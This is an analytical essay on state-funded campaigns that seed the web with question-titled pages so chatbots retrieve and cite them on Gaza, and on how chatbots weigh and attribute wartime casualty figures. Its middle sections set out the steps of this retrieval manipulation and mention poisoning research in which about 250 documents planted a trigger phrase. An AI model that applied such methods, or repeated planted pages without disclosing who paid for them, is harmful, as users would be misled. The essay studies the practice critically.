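The sites disclose who pays for them. Clock Tower X's *Promised Reform, Old Practice* (2026), a Paxpoint article about Palestinian Authority payments to prisoners, states that the firm distributes it on behalf of Israel. Parscale told the Washington Examiner that he had declared everything in his filings and was correcting false claims by Iran. He called it "ethical and critical" to have accurate information in AI systems.

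### The Hanover Institute

The US advertising agency Piro created the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which looks like a Washington think tank, while working for Havas and the Israeli government's advertising agency. The institute began publishing on 6 August 2026 and put out at least 100 reports in just over a week, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026).

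The reports have no named authors. The institute says it withholds names because findings should be judged by their sources and because the subject attracts harassment. Responsible Statecraft checked 12 of the reports with AI-detection software, which classed all of them as machine-written. Such software makes mistakes, but 100 reports in about a week would be hard to write without AI.

Many titles are questions that people might type into a chatbot. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) lists one on casualty data, "Does Hamas Account for Deaths Caused by Hamas Itself?" The question is fair, but nobody knows how many deaths misfired rockets caused, so a page on the subject could lead readers to overestimate their share of the deaths.

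Another report is about whether Israel had a policy of starvation. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* quotes the report's argument that six documents from five organisations are only "a count of assertions". That would be right if the organisations had all repeated the same data, but if some had gathered their own, their agreement would be evidence even without a court ruling.

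The Hanover Institute's *How Gaza-War Headlines Name the Agent of Violence* (2026) is mostly careful, but its subtitle can mislead. Of the 1,976 headlines it covers, 381 describe a violent act, and 292 of those name who did it. Israel is the actor in 79.8 per cent of the 292. The page repeatedly includes the caveat that this largely reflects who was carrying out the attacks and is not evidence of media bias. But the subtitle reads that when a headline names an actor, "it is Israel 80% of the time and no one 23%". These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the first is out of 292 and the second out of 381. Out of 381, Israel's share is 61 per cent. A chatbot that retrieved only the subtitle would repeat the mismatched percentages without the caveat.

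Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg told Politico, which first reported the project, that Israel had hired the agency to put "accurate, sourced facts into the public record" and counter misinformation. Some of the institute's reports go against Israeli government claims. Netanyahu has promoted the theory that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents, and one report calls the evidence for it weak. The institute describes the research it cites as peer-reviewed and academic, but it often cites the Israeli military and foreign ministry.

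### What the sums of money cover

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $6 million | Clock Tower X's first contract, to the end of 2025 |
| $9 million | What Israel had paid Clock Tower X when Axios reported on it |
| $46.5 million | Clock Tower X's contract as reported in mid-2026 |
| $900,000 | An invoice to Piro for research, scripts and other content |
| $100,000 | A further two months of Piro's work |
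| At least $100 million | Israel's spending since 2023 to influence US opinion |

Adding these sums would count some money twice. Clock Tower X also does social media, advertising and text messages, though the $46.5 million is often described as the price of influencing chatbots. No published breakdown shows how much of it goes to the websites. The $9 million figure comes from Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*. The Washington Examiner describes a later contract with $6 million in fees and $3 million for advertising, which may be the same $9 million.

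The $100,000 is the safer figure for Hanover. Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* (2026) ties it to creating informational materials for the US public. Piro's $900,000 invoice mentions scriptwriting and distribution on social media, which suggests at least some of the money paid for other work. The $100 million, which Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* takes from Politico, covers all of Israel's efforts to influence Americans.

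### How generative engine optimisation is meant to work

Companies already use generative engine optimisation to get chatbots to recommend their products. Descriptions by the contractors and their critics suggest a process like this:

1. The agency looks for questions to which the web offers few or weak answers from the client's point of view. It also works out which pages chatbots read on the subject. Piro's list includes Reddit threads, YouTube transcripts and publishers' pages.
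2. It writes a page for each question, with the question as the title, a direct answer near the top, statistics, named sources and often a list of further questions. Parscale's team found that a factual tone, solid sources and tight organisation worked best.
3. It makes the page easy for software to read. The page is free, and Hanover's site has an llms.txt file, a plain-text guide to a website for language models.
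4. It tests the page. Parscale's team built a mock AI platform to see whether it would pick up content from their sites, then used the results to predict what real chatbots would retrieve.
5. When a user asks a similar question, the chatbot may retrieve the page and use or cite it.

None of these steps changes the model. Scott Stouffer, whose company Market Brew worked on Parscale's sites, told Axios that the aim is to make facts "eligible to be part of" the conversation. The method should therefore work best on questions that few pages cover. Thousands of pages give Gaza's death toll, so one more is unlikely to change the number in an answer, but far fewer discuss whether Hamas accounts for the deaths it causes.

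Pages could also enter the training text of later models, a process critics call "LLM poisoning". This would be slower and harder to detect, because an answer based on training text needn't cite anything. A repost of the Drop Site News article mentions research in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to affect a model. In that research, the documents made models produce gibberish in response to a hidden trigger phrase. Changing how a model answers ordinary questions about Gaza is a different task, because the new pages would have to compete with everything else written about the war.

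### Did chatbots cite the sites?

| Campaign | Tester | Chatbots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock Tower X | Axios | ChatGPT | No citations |
| Clock Tower X | Washington Examiner | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | No citations |
| Clock Tower X | Drop Site News | Several, including Perplexity and Copilot | Perplexity and Copilot cited its sites |
| Hanover Institute | Politico or Piro | ChatGPT, Perplexity | Both cited it |
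| Hanover Institute | Novara Media | ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity | No citations |
| Hanover Institute | The Jerusalem Post | Perplexity | Relied heavily on it |

Accounts of the first Hanover test conflict. Calcalist attributes it to Politico's own investigation, while Novara Media writes that Piro ran it. Piro sells this service and has an incentive to report success, so the result is weak evidence until Politico's role is clear. The Jerusalem Post's test avoids this problem because its own reporters asked the question. They asked whether the Israeli military was the most moral army, which is almost identical to the title of a Hanover report, and Perplexity drew heavily on the institute. The similar wording favoured Piro, but people do ask chatbots questions worded that way.

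The tests that found nothing don't show that the campaigns failed. If a chatbot cites Hanover in one answer out of ten, someone who asks ten questions has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no citation of it. Novara Media doesn't report how many questions it asked. Axios ran its test before Drop Site did, when Clock Tower X's pages had been online for less time. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using its sites, but declined to publish data.

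Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude's search results vary because it relies on an outside service, and that the company reviews cases in which Claude shows users low-quality sources. A site that chatbots cite in August may therefore be gone from their answers by December. So far, Perplexity is the only chatbot independently reported to have cited Hanover.

### A citation is not yet a changed answer

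One of Drop Site's examples is a question to Perplexity about whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Democracy Now!'s *Trump's Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026) reports that Perplexity answered "Yes" and gave a Clock Tower X site as its top source. Nobody reports asking it the same question with that site removed from its search results, so the example shows that Perplexity cited the site but not that the site changed its answer.

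Siskind describes a case in which ChatGPT did not adopt the headline figures from pages it cited. It said Israel controlled more than 50 per cent of Gaza, but cited Al Jazeera and Palestinian pages with headline figures of 70 and 81 per cent, respectively. She treats this as a factual conflict, but the pages counted no-go zones and areas under displacement orders, which can be larger than the area that troops control. A page can also shape an answer without being cited, for example if the model reads ten pages and lists three.

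Several things have to happen before a page changes an answer. Suppose that a chatbot searches the web for 80 per cent of questions on a subject, the search returns the page in 10 per cent of those cases, the model uses it half the time, and the page changes the conclusion in one of five answers that use it. The share of answers that change is then

0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 8 in 1,000, although the model would have used the page in 40. These numbers are invented, and for a rare question with few competing pages the second could be much higher. To measure the real effect, researchers could run the same question many times with and without the page among the search results, and compare the figures, the attribution and the conclusions.

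They should also record whether the answer tells users who paid for the page, because someone who reads only the chatbot's summary won't see the disclosure line at the bottom of the page. According to the repost of Drop Site's article, when asked about Paxpoint by name, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini said it was part of an Israeli influence operation, but Perplexity and Copilot did not. Responsible Statecraft adds that some chatbots often cite Clock Tower X's sites without any such warning.

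### Influence on the other side

The documented contracts are Israeli, but other parties may also be trying to influence chatbots. FARA filings reveal only campaigns whose agents register, so a government or armed group working in secret won't appear in them. The evidence about pro-Palestinian influence is of a different kind, and most of it comes from groups that support Israel.

The most important claim is the ADL's allegation, made in March 2025, that at least 30 Wikipedia editors had worked together to get around the site's rules and slant its coverage of the conflict. Siskind repeats the allegation but cites no evidence that a government or Hamas directed the editors. Nobody has measured whether their edits changed any chatbot's answers. If the allegation is right, the effect could still be larger than Hanover's, because chatbots cited Wikipedia in answering 80 per cent of Siskind's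 questions.

Siskind also describes Al Jazeera's many citations as a success in generative engine optimisation. But she attributes them to the outlet publishing a great deal and letting anyone read it, which it could do without trying to influence chatbots. Al Jazeera and Google discussed a partnership on AI and journalism in November 2025, but this isn't evidence that Qatar paid to change answers about Gaza.

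ChatGPT cited some sources much closer to armed groups, including Al Mayadeen, a Lebanese outlet that the US State Department links to Hezbollah, and The Palestine Chronicle, which members of Congress have accused of ties to Hamas. It cited The Palestine Chronicle three times on Gaza, and Al Mayadeen when asked how Egypt and Qatar had helped Israel secure a ceasefire. The first 100 Google results for that question included nothing from Al Mayadeen, so ChatGPT's search must have ranked pages differently. This doesn't show whether Al Mayadeen had designed its page for chatbots.

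## When a wartime report counts as established, and how an answer should state it

A chatbot can state a claim from the pages it finds as fact, attribute it to whoever made it, report that the evidence conflicts, or decline to answer. The right choice depends on the evidence, and an answer about Gaza's dead will often need more than one of these approaches. The research on pluralism and the developers' rules discussed below concern contested subjects in general, while the evidence on the label "Hamas-run" concerns this war's casualty figures.

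### How much a statement is worth as evidence

A statement supports a claim to the extent that the speaker would have been less likely to make it if the claim were false. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × P(statement | claim true) / P(statement | claim false).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50 per cent chance that a strike killed civilians, and the army that carried it out says it killed none. If the army would say this in 90 per cent of cases when it is true and 60 per cent when it is false, the ratio of these rates is 1.5, and the probability that no civilians died rises only from 50 to 60 per cent. Suppose instead that the army admits killing civilians. If it would admit this in 30 per cent of cases when it had killed civilians and 2 per cent when it had not, the ratio is 15, and the probability that civilians died rises from 50 to 94 per cent.

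An admission that hurts the party making it is much stronger evidence than a claim that helps it, provided that the party really made the admission. The Israeli briefing of January 2026 was anonymous, so it counts for less than an official statement would.

Independent methods can also settle a claim, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Two checks with a ratio of 5 each have a combined ratio of 25, which raises a 50 per cent probability to 96 per cent. The household survey counts as a second source, but a news site that repeats the ministry's total adds no evidence because it copies the first source.

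Direct evidence, such as dated footage or a weapon fragment that outsiders have examined, can also support an unqualified statement, but only about what it shows. For example, a video of a missile hitting a house can establish that the house was hit, but not who was inside.

| Evidence for the claim | How to state it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent methods agree, direct evidence shows it, or the party it hurts admits it on the record | Flatly | Tens of thousands of people have died from violence in Gaza |
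| One body's count, which outside checks support | Attributed, with the result of the checks | The ministry had recorded 74,812 deaths by 5 December 2026 |
| Only an interested party's word | Attributed, noting that nobody else has confirmed it | Israel killed about 80 Hamas fighters in the month to 26 November 2026 |
| Good evidence for different answers | As a dispute, with the evidence for each | Whether two-thirds or over four-fifths of the dead were civilians |
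| No usable evidence | As unknown | How many people misfired rockets killed |

The last row justifies leaving out a number, but not refusing to answer. An answer can still tell the user something true, such as "Nobody knows how many, and Israel has published no estimate."

A claim can also move between rows. A chatbot that stated Israel's original toll of 1,400 for the 7 October attack as fact would have been wrong. If it had attributed the figure to Israel, it would only have been out of date.

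### When people agree and the evidence doesn't

Public disagreement is a poor guide to which row a claim belongs in. Many people still think the ministry inflated its total, although the independent estimates are higher than its count. Other claims have little evidence even though nearly everyone repeats them.

Anchorage Daily News' *The media navigates a war of words for reporting on Gaza* (2023) lists Reuters, the Associated Press, MSNBC, Politico, The New York Times and Axios as having initially indicated that an Israeli air strike was to blame for the explosion at al-Ahli hospital. These reports relied on statements by the Gaza Health Ministry, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

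The New York Times attributed its claim in the original headline, which Michigan Public (2023) quotes as "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinians say." The words "Palestinians say" cover three claims (who attacked, how many died and where), but readers can't tell from them that nobody else had confirmed any of the three. A chatbot that copied this style would satisfy a rule that every claim needs a source, but many of its users would still believe all three claims.

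### Two forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model could serve people with different values and views. It defines an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Each definition accepts either evidence or agreement, and for this war the two often conflict. The claim that the UN halved the toll in May 2024 could count as reasonable because many people believe it, although the record refutes it.

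The first form of pluralism is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its response to a question covers all the reasonable answers. This works well for the question of whether Israel's campaign was justified, where a good answer sets out several moral and legal positions.

For a death toll, the window of reasonable answers depends on who defines it. Sorensen and colleagues propose surveying a population, grouping similar answers and keeping those with enough support. That would admit a toll of 680,000 if enough people believed it. They also propose listing the unreasonable answers and checking whether a response implies any of them. The second method suits casualty questions better because the record already rules out several popular claims. If evidence were the only test, the window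 for violent deaths up to early January 2025 would be roughly the household survey's interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The answer should still include the ministry's 49,090, but as a count of recorded deaths.

The second form is distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population G would:

P(model answers y | x) = P(a member of G answers y | x).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of a population think the toll is about 75,000, 35 per cent think it is 30,000 and 25 per cent think it is 200,000. Of every 100 people who ask the model, 60 will get a number that the evidence contradicts. Each person reads only one answer, so none of them will see the distribution. The model would also give different tolls depending on whether G was the population of Israel or of Egypt, and a successful propaganda campaign would change its answers even if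 the actual toll stayed the same.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model repeats common opinions more often even when they are harmful, and that nobody has settled whose views a general product like ChatGPT should represent. They recommend the method for tasks such as simulating a population or testing a survey. It would suit a researcher who wants to predict what Israelis or Palestinians would say if asked for the toll, since correcting their mistakes would make the simulation less accurate.

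They also describe steerable pluralism, in which a model reflects a perspective that someone specifies. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation, where a model adapts to one user's values, as a form of this. A user who asks how the Israeli military describes a strike should get the military's description. But a chatbot that adjusted the death toll to its user's politics would produce, by design, the kind of gap researchers found between GPT-3.5's Hebrew and Arabic answers.

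*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that trains one small model to give several perspectives by itself. An earlier system used separate models for different communities and needed another model to merge their answers. A model trained the new way might also give several perspectives on questions that have a documented answer, so anyone training one for a news product should test it on death tolls as well as on moral dilemmas.

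### The case for attribution and the case against false balance

The best argument for attributing every figure, whichever side issued it, is that an attributed statement stays true even if the figure is later corrected. "Health officials reported 500 dead" remained true after the evidence no longer supported that number. A chatbot can't check deaths in person, and it may repeat the same mistake to a very large number of people. A uniform rule also makes favouritism easier to detect, because an auditor can count how often answers name the source of Israeli and of Palestinian figures.

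The best argument against false balance is that if every denial turned a fact into a dispute, either party could remove a fact from chatbot answers by denying it. The answer "The Gaza Health Ministry says 74,812, but Israel disputes this" includes a source and mentions both sides, but readers will probably conclude that the true number is lower. Israel has published no rival total, and the independent estimates suggest that the true number is higher.

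Tests for political bias may push developers towards such answers. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that there is no consensus on what political bias in AI is, and that models focused on accuracy can look biased when the facts favour one side. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* reports that OpenAI never defines bias in its test, which checks for one-sided coverage, among other things. A grader could mark an answer as one-sided because it doesn't include an Israeli rebuttal, even when no rebuttal exists.

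The disagreement is about whether a chatbot can judge evidence well enough to say which side is right. In the first hours after a strike, it usually can't. Many of the chatbot errors Full Fact found came before anyone had published a fact-check, and far fewer afterwards. At that early stage, it is safer for an answer to attribute claims without saying which is right. Once outside checks exist, leaving them out is misleading, so the answer can keep the attribution and add one sentence on what the checks found.

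A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec* suggests separating empirical claims from value judgments as another way to avoid false equivalence. An answer could state that most of the dead were civilians and then present opposing views on whether the campaign was proportionate. Many disputes about Gaza involve both empirical claims and value judgments, but the suggestion doesn't help with purely factual ones, such as how many of the dead were fighters.

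### What the developers' rules imply

In the 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) tells models to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources. Where there are several perspectives, models should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". The definitions by Sorensen and colleagues combine the same two tests. OpenAI doesn't explain what to do when a view meets only one of them, such as the claim that the ministry grossly inflated its total, which is widely accepted in some countries but has little evidential support.

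OpenAI also warns against false neutrality where there is no valid opposing perspective, but its examples are easy ones, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and give little guidance on a disputed toll. Its rule that no topic is off limits is more useful here. OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a polarising event as "itself a form of agenda", so a chatbot that declined to give the toll because the war is controversial would break that rule. In one example under the rule, a user asks about Tiananmen Square, and the approved answer calls the events of 1989 a massacre and describes China's censorship of the subject. OpenAI evidently doesn't treat an event as a matter of opinion just because a government refuses to acknowledge it. Applied to Gaza, that would favour stating the results of independent checks even if one side objects.

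In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence even when official scientific or government bodies disagree. Claude could therefore say that the true toll is probably above the ministry's count, even if a government disputed it. Anthropic also forbids creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, so Claude can't add "but Israel disputes this" when that would lead readers to expect a lower number. It considers deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy a breach of honesty.

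In its constitution, Anthropic asks for multiple perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", but it doesn't specify whose consensus counts. This matters for casualty questions because demographers largely agree that the Gaza Health Ministry undercounted deaths, while politicians and the public don't.

OpenAI tells its models to avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics unless they are quoting or citing a source, and Anthropic prefers its models to use neutral terms over politically loaded ones. A chatbot that searches in Turkish may need these rules. TRT Haber's *Katil İsrail'in Gazze'ye düzenlediği saldırılarda son 48 saatte 18 Filistinli hayatını kaybetti*, from late November 2026, correctly attributes a total of 74,772 to the ministry, but its headline opens with words that mean "murderous Israel". An answer can use the total without repeating that description.

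The two companies differ more on what a business may do when it builds a product on their models. OpenAI lets explicit instructions override its defaults of objectivity and honesty, although using a model to mislead people may break its separate usage policies. It does require ChatGPT itself to prevent outside customisation that would bias what users learn. Anthropic lets a business turn off balanced perspectives, for example for debate practice, but forbids it from making Claude give users false information that could deceive them. A company could therefore build a one-sided Claude product about the war, but could not have it give a false casualty figure.

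In July 2025, xAI published rules telling Grok to seek sources from all parties on controversial queries. That instruction would at least lead Grok to collect both the ministry's and the military's claims, but it includes no method for weighing them. OpenAI's rule on objectivity and Anthropic's guidance on political topics do not cover whether to call the ministry "Hamas-run" or how to distinguish a recorded count from a statistical estimate.

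Published rules are also weak evidence of what a chatbot does. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's rules a "north star" and presents separate tests of how well OpenAI's models follow them. A useful addition would be a question about the Gaza toll, asked every month and graded against the ministry's total for that day.

### What "Hamas-run" tells the reader

Calling the Gaza Health Ministry "Hamas-run" tells readers who controls it. Without that label, they could take the ministry for a neutral civil service, whereas they already know that the Israeli military is a party to the war. The ADL argues that news outlets that leave out Hamas's control are hiding a source's clear bias. It quotes Luke Baker, a former Reuters bureau chief in Jerusalem, who said that Hamas has an incentive to inflate civilian casualties and that health officials who don't give the tolls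 it wants risk serious consequences.

The label "Hamas-run" is also incomplete. Snopes cites a Reuters report that the Palestinian Authority in the West Bank, dominated by Hamas's main rival, Fatah, still had formal responsibility for the ministry. Nor does the label show whether the ministry's numbers have been right. Many readers will take it as a hint that they are too high, but outside checks found the overall total too low.

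HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media monitor, quotes the Associated Press's reasons for using the ministry's figures. The AP pointed out that UN agencies had cited them throughout four wars and that the Red Cross uses them. This is partly an argument from popularity, since an organisation can repeat a number without checking it. HonestReporting objects that the ministry first gave 500 deaths for the hospital explosion and later lowered the figure. That is a fair criticism of the ministry's first-night tolls, but it has little bearing on a register the ministry has compiled by name over three years. The label is most useful for a new incident, when readers can judge a figure only by its source's reputation.

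News organisations differ in how often they use the label "Hamas-run". *Media Analysis*, a study critical of the BBC, examined 706 articles from the BBC, CNN, Al Jazeera and The Guardian. The BBC used the label in 79 per cent of cases and The Guardian in 33 per cent. The BBC replied that the label lets audiences judge for themselves, and that it regularly mentions that the UN considers the figures credible. The study then found the UN's view in only two of 144 BBC articles with the label. A chatbot that retrieves these articles will usually find the label without the UN's view.

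Usage also changes over time. Almost eight months into the war, HonestReporting complained in *Media Outlets Quietly Stop Referring to the Gaza Ministry of Health’s Hamas Affiliation* that some outlets had dropped the label again. A chatbot's wording may therefore depend on who published its sources and when.

Some people use the label to dismiss a figure. In a July 2025 post on X, the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation equated "local health officials" with Hamas and called the ministry the propaganda arm of a terrorist organisation. It then said that 19 people had been trampled to death and one stabbed. The foundation ran food distribution sites in Gaza, so it too had an interest in how the deaths were explained. An answer that labelled only the ministry would have presented the foundation as a humanitarian group without warning readers of that interest.

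Israeli figures get no label equivalent to "Hamas-run," which prompts readers to doubt the ministry's total. "The military says it killed 24,000 fighters" identifies the source but doesn't mention that the military has published no names. AlShebli and colleagues found that Western outlets cast doubt disproportionately on Palestinian tolls, but they compared reports about casualties on each side, not how outlets treat Israel's claims about dead fighters.

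The Associated Press's rule for another loaded word, "terrorist," could help here. According to Ynetnews, the agency doesn't call particular groups or acts terrorist in its own voice. It describes what happened, and uses the word only in quotations or when attributing it to someone. A chatbot could likewise describe each source's role and record instead of attaching an adjective, so that readers don't have to guess what a label implies. For example, the ministry is part of the Hamas-led government, and independent studies found its total too low. The Israeli military is a party to the war and hasn't published the evidence for its count of fighters.

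### One question at three dates

The answer to "How many people have been killed in Gaza?" should give a number, its date, who counted, what the count covers and what is still in dispute. A good answer on 10 November 2023 would have been:

> The Gaza Health Ministry, part of the Hamas-led government, has recorded 11,078 deaths as of 10 November 2023. The count includes civilians and fighters but leaves out people still under the rubble. Nobody has independently estimated the total for this war. The ministry's totals held up well in earlier wars, but US President Joe Biden has said he has no confidence in its figures.

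The sentence naming the counter could have gone out of date first. After 10 November the collapse of hospital services in northern Gaza stopped the ministry from updating its total for a time, and the Government Media Office issued figures instead. An answer from later that month would have had to name the press office as its source and explain the change. The sentence about Biden was out of date by March 2024, when he himself told Congress that more than 30,000 Palestinians had died. On 31 May 2024, a good answer would have been:

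> The Gaza Health Ministry, part of the Hamas-led government, has recorded 36,284 deaths as of 31 May 2024. The count includes civilians and fighters but not people still under the rubble. By the end of April the ministry had fully identified 24,686 of the dead. Nobody has independently estimated the total. The UN lowered its figures for women and children this month because it changed its source, not because the toll fell.

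The sentence saying that nobody had estimated the total became false in January 2025, when the capture–recapture study appeared. The number of identified dead also became badly outdated. On 5 December 2026, the date of the latest total that WAFA reported, a good answer would be:

> About 75,000 people, and probably more, have died from violence in Gaza since October 2023. The Gaza Health Ministry, part of the Hamas-led government, had recorded 74,812 deaths as of 5 December 2026. Its count includes civilians and fighters but not people still under the rubble. Two independent studies found that the count missed many deaths in the first 15 months, but nobody has measured the gap since. Most of the dead were civilians, though estimates of their share range from 58 to 86 per cent.

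This answer is the first of the three to open with a flat statement, because independent estimates now support the claim. It also omits the May 2024 dispute over the UN's tables, because that dispute is settled. The sentence on coverage is the same at all three dates, so a chatbot could safely give that part from memory, but it should look up the rest.

The exact total will go out of date first. Palestine News Network's *1,369 Palestinians Killed in Gaza Since Cease-Fire Took Effect, Medical Sources Say* (2026) gave a total of 73,783 on 12 September, up 1,029 in 84 days, or about 12 a day. Only about a third of the rise up to the end of November came from people killed since the ceasefire, so a chatbot that compared the two totals and reported a thousand new killings would be wrong, even if it attributed both numbers correctly.

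Now compare an answer that tries to be fair by averaging:

> Palestinian officials say 74,812 people have died, while Israeli officials have put the toll at about 70,000. The true number is probably around 72,400.

The average of 72,406 is calculated correctly, but nobody has counted that number of dead. The Israeli figure comes from the anonymous briefing of January 2026, when the ministry's total was 71,667, so most of the apparent disagreement comes from ten months of additional records. The average is also lower than the ministry's count, which the independent studies found to be too low.

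Averaging misleads even more when the reports concern a single strike. Suppose a hospital correctly reports 20 dead and the military reports 4. The average is 12, and it would fall to 10 if the military reported none. Each death that one side leaves out lowers the average by half a death. The chatbot should give both numbers, name who issued each, and say whether either side has published the names of the dead.
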